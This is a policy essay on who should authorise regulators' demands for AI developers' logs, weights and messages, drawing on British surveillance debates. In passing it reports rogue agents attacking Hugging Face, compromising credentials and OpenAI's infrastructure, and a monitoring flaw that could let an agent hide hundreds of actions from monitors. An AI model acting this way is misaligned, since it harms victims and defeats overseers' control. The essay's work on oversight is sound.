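A reviewer could plausibly stop as few as 3% of improper applications. British commissioners refused about one in 680 warrants to intercept or hack particular targets in 2024. If 5% of those warrants had been improper and every refusal had been correct, the commissioners would have stopped about 3% of the improper ones. Utah's judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, so if 5% of those had been improper, the judges would have stopped at most 40% of them. Both estimates are rough, because nobody knows the real share of improper applications in either system and refusals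 don't include warrants that a reviewer narrowed.

Whether *r* is 3% or 30% matters more than whether the reviewer is called a judge, a tribunal or a commissioner. If the agency has left something out, as the FBI did in its applications to surveil Carter Page, a reviewer who reads only the agency's papers is likely to have an *r* near 3%. A reviewer who also hears from the developer can learn what is missing. The hearing would add to the delay, but in the weights case raising *r* from 3% to 10% would be worth $17.5 million a demand, enough to cover the cost of 17 more days of delay.

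A slow reviewer who catches little is the worst choice for both kinds of demand. If a legislature cannot fund technical advice or a hearing for the developer, it would do better to forbid copying model weights, or to allow it only in narrowly defined cases, than to create an approval process that companies and voters might mistake for protection.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula counts only the benefit of demands that a reviewer stops, but officials may drop a weak demand if they know someone independent will read it. In the weights case, cutting the improper share from 5% to 4% would save $50 million per demand, five times the cost of the delay. Published refusal rates can't show this effect.

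The formula also omits the cost of wrongly refusing proper demands. Suppose a reviewer refused 1% of proper demands for weights, and each refusal left undetected a danger that cost $1 billion on average. That would add $9.5 million per demand to the cost of prior approval. Prior approval would still be worth having at an *r* of 30%, but the case against it would be much stronger at 3%.

An average value of *p* hides the cases that matter most. Demands on a company that has never quarrelled with the government might almost all be proper, while demands on a vocal critic might often be retaliation. A judge found that the FTC's demand to Media Matters probably was. Retaliation can also silence other critics who never receive a demand, a harm that doesn't fit into *H* as a sum of money. A legislature concerned about retaliation could require prior approval of demands for a named company's internal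 messages even where the calculation didn't favour it.

*H* and *L* also often fall on different people. With the logs, customers lose their privacy, while the companies exposed to the same flaw lose money during the delay. Adding the two together treats a gain to one group as making up for a loss to the other, which a court applying privacy law would not do.

The result for weights also depends heavily on *H*, which nobody can measure. With the other figures unchanged, prior approval is worthwhile only if *H* exceeds about $670 million. The developer may have spent less than that on the model, so the case for prior approval depends mostly on what thieves could do with the model and on the competitive lead the developer would lose. An official who thinks leaked weights would do little harm, perhaps because open models are only months behind, could reasonably decide against prior approval.

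Finally, the formula counts only the harm from improper demands. A thief can still steal a copy that an agency has excellent reasons to hold, and reviewing those reasons would not prevent the theft. The reviewer can reduce that risk only by asking whether the agency needs a copy at all.

### Access in place instead of a copy

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says investigators of a serious AI incident need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour with automated classifiers. For a deeper inquiry, METR would also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Investigators could do all the technical work on the developer's own machines, and would almost have to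 do the retraining there, since few agencies have the chips for it.

*Expanding External Access* describes interfaces that let evaluators use some white-box methods while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. It also recommends safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

The developer, however, might watch the tests and prepare for the next ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes secure environments that stop information from leaking and stop the developer from seeing or influencing the tests. One version uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that hide data even from whoever runs the machine. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in real use. Until it works on full-size models,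 an agency would have to rely on rooms, devices and people.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They read internal code and documents on OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. The review covered the software around the models, not their weights, but it is good evidence that two people with deep access can find serious problems without taking anything off-site.

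Access in place fails when the developer makes it too short or too narrow. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first invited investigators for two days and later asked them back twice. They learned only on their last day how the agents had organised themselves, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They also had to use AI models to read the transcripts, which tended to accept the rogue agents' reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, in which the agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

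More time and a wider scope would have solved most of these problems, and an authorising body could order both. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An order could set a minimum number of days, name the incidents it covers and forbid the developer from choosing the inspectors. The same body could quickly settle disputes over what inspectors may see, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for private audits. It also recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A regulator could do the same to discourage refusals.

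Incident logs, by contrast, are usually better copied than read in place. An agency with copies can read them for months in its own offices and with its own tools, and a court can later order it to delete them. Reading in place mainly suits the parts that contain passwords or customers' conversations.

Developers are already setting up arrangements that an order could use. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The first it has named is Accenture, which it will pay and with which it already has a joint business group. Six METR researchers will also have that level of access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level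 access to assess AI risks*. His point applies equally to an agency's inspectors, who could read only what they had time for, even if they had a copy of the weights.

Giving an agency a copy of a model's weights also makes them less secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites research suggesting that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years, and proposes keeping them in as few places as possible. If a developer and an agency each had a 2% chance a year of having the weights stolen, storing them in both places would raise the annual chance of theft to almost 4%.

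Organisations that evaluate models are targets themselves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and used about $600,000 of computing credits over three weeks. In May, a group that may have been looking for access to leading models probed METR's systems while a flaw in a public website made some sensitive data from private models reachable from outside. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never got the data. METR knew it held secrets and had invested in protecting them, so an agency new to this work might do worse.

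Sometimes an agency will have a good reason to want a copy anyway. Its tests may be secret, for example because they use classified information about nuclear weapons, and it might not trust the developer's servers to keep them secret. Officials with security clearance could instead run the tests on an isolated machine in a guarded room at the developer's site and wipe the machine afterwards. The developer may also be collapsing, or inspectors may have caught it swapping one model for another. In such cases the agency should have to show the authorising body why inspection failed or would fail. S. 2938, the Senate bill that would let the Energy Secretary take weights on request, requires no such explanation.

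### Acting first and confirming within a fixed time

Some emergencies leave no time for even a fast review. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised credentials on four other platforms, The Decoder reported. An official who had read OpenAI's logs on the first day could have warned all of them. British, Canadian and American surveillance law lets officials act at once in such cases and seek approval within days.

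An emergency procedure for AI demands could first require a senior official to state in writing what the danger was and why it could not wait. The agency would send this statement to the authorising body when it served the demand on the developer. That would stop the agency from promising approval and then never seeking it, as could happen with the FBI's exigent letters. The developer would have to preserve everything relevant and hand over the logs immediately, but could send its objections to the authorising body.

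A 72-hour limit would be reasonable because it matches the time New York allows for an incident report. The law should count hours rather than working days, so that weekends do not extend the limit as they do for urgent British warrants. If the authorising body does not decide in time, the demand should lapse, to give the agency a reason to send a complete application.

If the body refused, the agency would delete the material along with any copies and notes, and tell every office that had received it to do the same. A named official would certify the deletion, and an inspector would check it against the storage logs. The agency should not be allowed to use the material to fine the developer, since it would then gain from an improper emergency demand. It should not have to withdraw warnings it had already given to victims. If the developer wanted to sue, a court could keep one sealed copy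 as evidence.

The invented figures for incident logs also support confirmation after the event. If the later reviewer catches the same 30% of improper demands and can undo 80% of their harm, confirmation saves *p* × *r* × *s* × *H*, or $24,000 per demand, without making anyone wait. It is worthwhile if the review costs less than that.

Officials may come to use the emergency route routinely. A law on demands for information from AI developers could require the authorising body to publish every year how many demands were urgent and how many of those it refused, which the British figures don't show.

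For a copy of the weights, *s* is zero, so confirming the demand afterwards saves nothing. An emergency power should therefore allow only preservation, supervised access and on-site inspection. If thieves were stealing a model, the agency would need to help the developer shut them out, and holding another copy would not do that.

The harder case is a developer that seems about to destroy a model's weights to hide what the model did. The agency could then have the weights encrypted on the developer's premises and give the only key to the authorising body. If that body approved the demand, it would release the key under conditions for storage and use. If it refused, it would destroy the key, leaving the agency with weights that nobody could read.

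## How the choice of authoriser affects accountability

If an agency demands unnecessary logs from an AI developer, or loses logs that it needed, people will want someone to answer for it. They may want someone to give reasons for the demand, face questions about it in public, overturn it, or lose a job, an election or a criminal case over it.

| Who approves | Who must give reasons | Who can face public questions | Who can overturn the order | Who might suffer for a bad one |
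|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency (FTC) | The agency, briefly, to the recipient | The agency's chair | A judge, if the recipient resists | Commissioners, whom the president can dismiss |
| European Commission | Its officials, to the provider | The responsible commissioner | The EU courts, if the provider sues | The whole Commission, if the European Parliament votes it out |
| Minister or president | The minister, if the statute says so | The minister, unless the order is secret | A judge, if the company sues | The minister, through dismissal or an election |
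| Judge in a one-sided hearing | The agency, to the judge | The agency's head, but not the judge | The same judge or a higher court | An official who misled the judge |
| Tribunal | The agency, to the tribunal | The agency's head | A court, often on limited grounds | An official who misled the tribunal |
| Minister and commissioner | The minister, to the commissioner | The minister, unless the order is secret | The commissioner beforehand, a tribunal afterwards | The minister |

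An independent approver can insist on reasons and refuse a demand, but should not be punished for an honest mistake, because a judge whom the government could punish for an unwelcome decision would not be independent. Moving the decision from a minister to a judge therefore increases scrutiny of demands but reduces the approver's own accountability for mistakes. British politicians and lawyers argued for most of 2015 about whether this trade-off was worthwhile.

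### The British debate of 2015

Ministers had signed British interception warrants for centuries. According to *The Authorisation of Surveillance* (Clapham, 2015), a proclamation of 1663 forbade anyone to open letters without a Secretary of State's warrant, and in the 1950s an official committee under Lord Birkett considered and rejected a role for judges. After Edward Snowden's leaks, three reviews reported within five months of each other, and each gave a different answer on who should authorise warrants.

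In March 2015, the UK parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies argued that ministers should keep the power to authorise warrants (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2015). They said a judge can consider only whether a warrant is lawful, while a minister can also refuse a lawful warrant that would do more harm than good if it became public. Their example was the 2013 dispute between Germany and the United States over reports that American spies had listened to Angela Merkel's phone. The committee thought the agencies might get more warrants approved if judges made the decision. It also argued that ministers have to justify their decisions to the public.

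Witnesses told the Intelligence and Security Committee that ministers had too little time for the job and were too inclined to put security first. Eric Metcalfe of JUSTICE, a law reform group, found it extraordinary that police needed a judge to search a house when a minister alone could let an agency listen to someone's calls. The committee replied that officials and lawyers weeded out weak applications before they reached the minister. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, had told it that this was why she refused few warrants. At a public hearing, she said she did sometimes question whether a warrant was proportionate or ask for more information (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2014).

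In June 2015, David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended in *A Question of Trust* that senior judges, sitting as commissioners, replace ministers in issuing warrants. His first reason was workload. In 2014 the Home Secretary had personally authorised 2,345 interception and property warrants and renewals, while also running immigration, policing and counter-terrorism. He did not accuse recent ministers of abuse, but thought that neither the British public nor foreigners could be expected to take a minister's honesty on trust. He added that American technology companies were used to judges and could not see why they should obey a politician. Retired judges were also already approving the police's most intrusive surveillance, apparently without trouble.

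The committee predicted that judges would approve more warrants than ministers, but the Foreign Office had told Anderson that judges might refuse warrants that ministers would sign. If ministers were tempted to sign unlawful warrants, Anderson wrote, that was a strong argument for giving the decision to judges. In defence and foreign policy cases, he proposed that a minister certify that those interests required the warrant. A judge could depart from the certificate only on the limited grounds of judicial review. He thought domestic terrorism cases needed no certificate because terrorism is a crime and raises fewer diplomatic questions.

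In July the Independent Surveillance Review, a panel convened by the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, proposed in *A Democratic Licence to Operate* that a warrant's purpose should determine who authorises it. A judicial commissioner alone would approve warrants against serious crime, and the Home Secretary would receive a copy so that officials could follow trends. For national security warrants, a minister would decide and a commissioner would review the decision before the agency acted. In an emergency, the agency could start at once and the commissioner would have 14 days to review the decision. The panel's main practical disagreement with Anderson was that it wanted ministers to authorise counter-terrorism warrants.

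The three reviews had different evidence. Anderson's *The Investigatory Powers Bill*, written the following year, points out that the committee had looked only at the intelligence agencies, and that the panel, though it included former heads of all three agencies, had only limited access to secret material. His own review also covered the police and had fuller access, so his findings on how warrants worked in practice deserve some extra weight. This is less of a reason to prefer his view of who ought to decide, since that is partly a question about democracy.

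The prime minister's office at first rejected Anderson's proposal, saying that the authorities had to respond quickly. The Conservative MP David Davis replied that a system where one politician approved about ten warrants every working day was hardly quick. In November May announced the double lock, which she told MPs would provide both democratic and judicial accountability, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 4th November 2015* (2015). The double lock applied to intrusive warrants in general, so May had adopted the panel's scheme for national security warrants and extended it to crime warrants.

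Labour's Andy Burnham welcomed the plan in the Commons, but within days he wrote to May to complain that it lacked proper judicial authorisation (Eaton (2015), *Labour demands stronger safeguards in Investigatory Powers Bill*). By contrast, two former Labour Home Secretaries, Charles Clarke and John Reid, told MPs in March 2016 that they would have left the decision with ministers. Reid accepted judges only as a check on the process, and thought that making them joint decision-makers would harm operations such as hostage rescues (TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2016)).

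Anderson's certificate could be useful for AI. A minister could certify whether a demand for a developer's logs would start a dispute with the developer's home government, which is a political question. Someone independent could decide whether the regulator needs the logs, since that is a legal and technical question that a minister has no particular advantage in answering.

### Ministers who may not discuss their orders

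The case for having ministers as authorisers rests heavily on their accountability to Parliament. An Intelligence Services Commissioner's report, in a copy posted by Privacy International (2018), sets out the official doctrine that each agency falls under a Secretary of State who answers to Parliament for what it does or fails to do. Anderson thought that in practice ministers were "rarely if ever" politically accountable for warrants. Revealing a warrant was an offence, governments would neither confirm nor deny that one existed, and prosecutors could not use intercepted material in court. He argued that any real accountability came from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and was the same whoever had signed the warrant.

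The Apple case is a fair test of this because the notice leaked within weeks, so Parliament could ask about it. On 24 February 2025, the Home Office was asked in a parliamentary question why it wanted access to Apple customers' data. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied on 4 March that the department did not comment on operational matters, including whether any notice existed (Parallel Parliament, *Home Office*, 2025). A freedom of information request also failed, as the ICO's decision shows, and Apple could not provide the information because the Act bound it to secrecy.

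Experts quoted in The Record's *UK silence over Apple ‘back door’ is unsustainable and unjustifiable, say experts* warned that the refusal to comment on the notice to Apple was damaging confidence in the UK government at home and abroad. Yet the government had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice. A minister who can brief reporters while refusing to answer Parliament controls the public discussion and is barely accountable.

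In an earlier case, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2023) did find wrongdoing, ruling that MI5 had failed for years to follow the legal safeguards on personal data. According to New Law Journal's *Spies under fire for secret surveillance* (2023), the tribunal found "very serious failings" going back to 2014, and found that successive Home Secretaries had ignored signs of them and carried on signing MI5's warrants. The tribunal did not quash any of the warrants. During the case, MI5 conceded that it had broken the rules between 2016 and 2019 and should have reported this, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2023).

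Suella Braverman, who had become Home Secretary only the previous autumn, answered to Parliament. In a written statement, she called the failings "historic" and stressed that MI5 had merely kept a small part of the material for too long, Euronews (2023) reported. So Parliament got an account, but from a minister who had not signed the warrants in question, and only because two campaign groups had gone to the tribunal. That supports Anderson. But the tribunal's remedy was modest too, and anyone who relies on it to hold ministers to account should expect findings more often than penalties.

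Ministers who defend their role tend to describe disasters that a warrant might have prevented. Sir David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, told the Intelligence and Security Committee that a minister should sign and then answer "if something terrible happens". Reid said that if a wrong decision cost 2,500 lives, bereaved families would blame the minister and not a judge. He was probably right, but this pressure mostly favours signing. Voters may punish a minister who refused a warrant that could have stopped a bomb, while a needless warrant usually stays secret. A minister deciding whether to demand an AI developer's logs would likewise have more to fear from missing a danger than from asking for too much.

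The Judicial Power Project, which argues that only ministers should issue warrants, says ministers face more exposing and personal accountability than judges do. That is true of public decisions, and it would also be true of many demands on AI developers, because the company knows about the demand and can usually talk about it. If a legislature wants ministers to answer for disclosure orders, it should require any gag on the developer to be approved separately and to have an expiry date.

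Agencies can also decline to discuss their investigations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency's investigation of AI companies on 30 September 2026 but gave no details (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency was no more open about its October demands. An agency has good reasons not to discuss an open inquiry. But the president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so anyone tracing responsibility for a demand may have to look to the White House, which can also refuse to discuss it.

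### "A judge signed it"

Outside approval can protect the official who asked for the demand. If the demand was a mistake, the agency can point to the judge's signature, and the judge can reply that the agency supplied the facts. Under the double lock, a minister can point to the commissioner, who can answer that she only reviewed the minister's reasoning. A member of the House of Lords raised a similar concern in the debate on the draft Investigatory Powers Bill, objecting that judges would now decide whether national security warrants took effect. Lord Bates replied for the government that the people accountable to the public should sign, but that a judicial element would raise public confidence (Parallel Parliament's *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill*).

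A minister's signature can shield people from accountability, as a judge's can. The Intelligence and Security Committee noted that a minister's warrant under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 removed criminal and civil liability for acts that would otherwise break British law. A judge's signature adds prestige, and a public that trusts judges more than politicians may ask fewer questions after hearing that a judge agreed.

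It is harder to establish whether a second signature makes the first signer careless. Clarke doubted that it would change a Home Secretary's behaviour, and Reid agreed. They meant that ministers already took warrants seriously, which two former ministers were likely to say. But if they were right, ministers would not become less careful because a judge also had to approve the warrant, which weakens both the shielding argument and the case for involving a judge.

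Outside approval helps accountability by creating a record. In the Carter Page case, inspectors could compare the FBI's sworn applications with its files, and the judges' approval did not protect the lawyer who had altered an email. Inspectors had less to compare when they examined national security letters, because most of the field offices they visited had kept no signed copies.

An approver's reasons provide a second record only if the approver has to write them down. British commissioners must explain a refusal but not an approval, and a Utah judge who approves a request hastily leaves little more than a time stamp. A law on AI demands could require a few sentences on every approval, explaining what the approver thought the agency needed and which narrower demand the approver considered. It could also limit the protection that an approval gives the agency. An approval would cover only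 the facts that the agency had disclosed, the demand would lapse if an official had left out something important, and the agency would remain responsible for keeping the material safe.

A judge's authorisation can also protect companies from criticism. A developer that hands over customers' conversations can tell them that a judge required it, which is easier to explain than a politician's letter, particularly abroad. The companies Anderson met in Silicon Valley seem to have felt this strongly.

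### The developer is not the public

Most of these procedures rely on the developer to object to a bad demand. That works better for model weights than for customers' conversations, which a developer may hand over without objecting. A developer might also resist a proper demand for incident logs because they would embarrass it, and would then favour an authoriser that often refuses demands or an agency that rarely makes them.

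If an agency never demands disclosure, there is nothing to appeal. After the July attack, no procedure described so far would have let Hugging Face ask an independent body to order OpenAI to disclose information. A victim can sue and seek the logs as evidence, but the New York Times waited about two years after filing its lawsuit for a final order on ChatGPT logs.

A developer can also litigate to delay disclosure, and the delay is longer if a challenge suspends the duty to comply. A challenge normally does so for a British information notice but not for an EU demand, so a developer with a weak case gains more from the British rule. One remedy is to require the developer to lodge the disputed logs, sealed, with the authorising body while the case runs. The developer could still win, but it would gain little from delay alone, and the agency would see the logs only after winning.

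Users, staff and people harmed have no part in most of this process, and users may never learn that a demand was made. During the passage of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Scottish MP Joanna Cherry proposed that people targeted by official hacking be told afterwards, but the committee did not agree, according to Open Rights Group's *IPBill Public Bill Committee*. Staff also risk being identified. Internal messages name the engineers who raised concerns, and if a demand describes one message too precisely, managers may guess who spoke to the regulator.

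### Advocates, published decisions and yearly figures

A public-interest advocate, a lawyer who argues before the authorising body, could represent some of the people who cannot appear there. The surveillance court in Washington already appoints outside lawyers in some cases. In London the Investigatory Powers Tribunal appoints its own counsel, as it did in the MI5 case and when Singh and a fellow judge heard the Home Office's request for secrecy about Apple's claim. These lawyers assist the judges and have no client. Open Rights Group's *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance* (2020) recommends a special advocate, whose role is closer to an opponent's, whenever the tribunal sits in secret, as well as a right of appeal.

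When AI developers face demands for disclosure, it is hard to decide whom the advocate should represent. Users who appear in the logs usually want less disclosure and people harmed by an AI agent usually want more, so one lawyer cannot argue for both. The authorising body could appoint an advocate for whichever group neither the agency nor the developer represents. That would often be the users in a dispute over customers' chats, and the victims where an agency has refused to act. The advocate would need access to the papers, technical help and the right to appeal.

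Established groups can take part too. In August 2026 the tribunal notified Liberty and Privacy International of Apple's second complaint (Liberty 2026). Giving notice takes a tribunal very little effort, and it brought in two organisations with experience of these cases and no commercial stake in the outcome.

Published decisions would help other agencies and developers. Open Rights Group proposes that the tribunal publish its judgments and reasons unless the government shows that secrecy is necessary. Removing an AI company's name from a decision may not hide its identity, because few developers build the most capable models and their incidents are often in the news. The authorising body could publish the parts that other agencies and developers can use once the incident is over. For example, a published decision that deployment logs were enough to explain a certain kind of failure would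 make it harder for another agency to ask for source code after a similar failure.

Yearly statistics are easier to produce but, for AI, probably less informative. If an authoriser sees eight demands in a year and refuses one, the refusal rate means almost nothing. Counts are still worth publishing because they reveal habits: how many demands were urgent, how many the authoriser narrowed, how often an agency passed the material to another, and whether anyone lost it. They also depend on agencies keeping records. SIS, the British foreign intelligence service, told the Intelligence and Security Committee that counting its operations against property overseas would be disproportionate, and the committee called such gaps unacceptable. The committee's published report replaced many of the totals it did have with asterisks.

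Inspectors can follow material after the approver's role has ended. The committee found that MI5 sometimes got into a suspect's property under another body's authority, such as a customs search of luggage, and that there was no formal process for telling the Home Secretary. The commissioner who reviewed the warrants did not routinely hear of it either. An agency that wanted a developer's logs could get them through another agency's demand, and the person who approved that demand might never know. An inspector with access to every agency's files could catch this.

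The committee preferred outside commissioners to inspectors general, who in other countries often work inside the agency they examine. The Justice Department's own inspector did expose the FBI's misuse of national security letters, but on Congress's orders, so who an inspector reports to may matter more than whether the inspector works inside the agency. Open Rights Group objects that the British oversight bodies answer to the executive rather than Parliament. According to the UK government's *Privacy Factsheet*, the 2016 bill did at least require the new commissioner to report to Parliament and the public on how agencies had used their powers.

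Besides reading reports, legislators could refer concerns to the tribunal. Dawson's House of Commons briefing on the bill records a proposal to let the Intelligence and Security Committee do this on Parliament's behalf for any investigatory power. An AI demand could then reach a judge even if it suited both the agency and the developer.

### One demand, four approvers

Suppose a logistics firm uses an AI agent to schedule deliveries, and the agent starts cancelling orders for hospital supplies. A regulator wants 90 days of logs for all 400 of the developer's business customers. The developer has offered the logistics firm's logs immediately and the rest if they prove necessary. The official who drafts the demand thinks the offer is inadequate and leaves it out of the papers. The regulator gets all the logs, and six months later a thief steals a contractor's laptop with the logs on it.

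If the agency approves its own demand, an official explains the investigation to a senior colleague, who signs. The demand states what the agency is investigating and what the developer must produce, but nobody has to explain why the agency needs 400 customers' logs instead of one customer's. The agency has to justify that to a judge only if the developer objects. If the logs are later stolen, the head of the agency explains the loss to legislators, and the other 399 customers may first learn of the demand from the news.

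A minister who signs the order hears the official's account and doesn't know about the offer. If the developer complains publicly, opposition legislators can ask why the government took hundreds of firms' records, and the minister has to defend the decision in person. The embarrassment may get the demand narrowed faster than a lawsuit would. If there is a gag, the minister can decline to comment. After the laptop is stolen, the minister may lose the job, but the official who left out the offer probably won't be named.

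An official who seeks a judge's approval has to swear to the facts and explain why the regulator needs every customer's logs. If the judge asks whether the developer has offered anything less, the official must disclose the offer or lie. Otherwise the judge will probably approve the demand, but the developer can then bring the letter containing its offer to court, and the official must explain the omission to the judge. The agency's head still answers to legislators for the theft of the logs, but can say that a judge approved the collection. Nobody questions the judge, although the order will show whether the judge set any conditions on storage.

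Double approval requires the most explanation. The official briefs the minister, the minister gives the commissioner written reasons, and the commissioner can ask about the 400 customers, which may reveal the offer. Afterwards the minister answers to legislators, and the commissioner's inspectors ask the agency about the laptop. But double approval also makes it easiest to shift blame, because the minister can cite the commissioner's approval and the commissioner can say that the minister's reasons were sound on the facts she had.

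A small rule would have helped on all four routes. Every application would have had to state any narrower offer the developer had made and name the official who drafted the application. Omitting such an offer would then have been a false statement by a named official.
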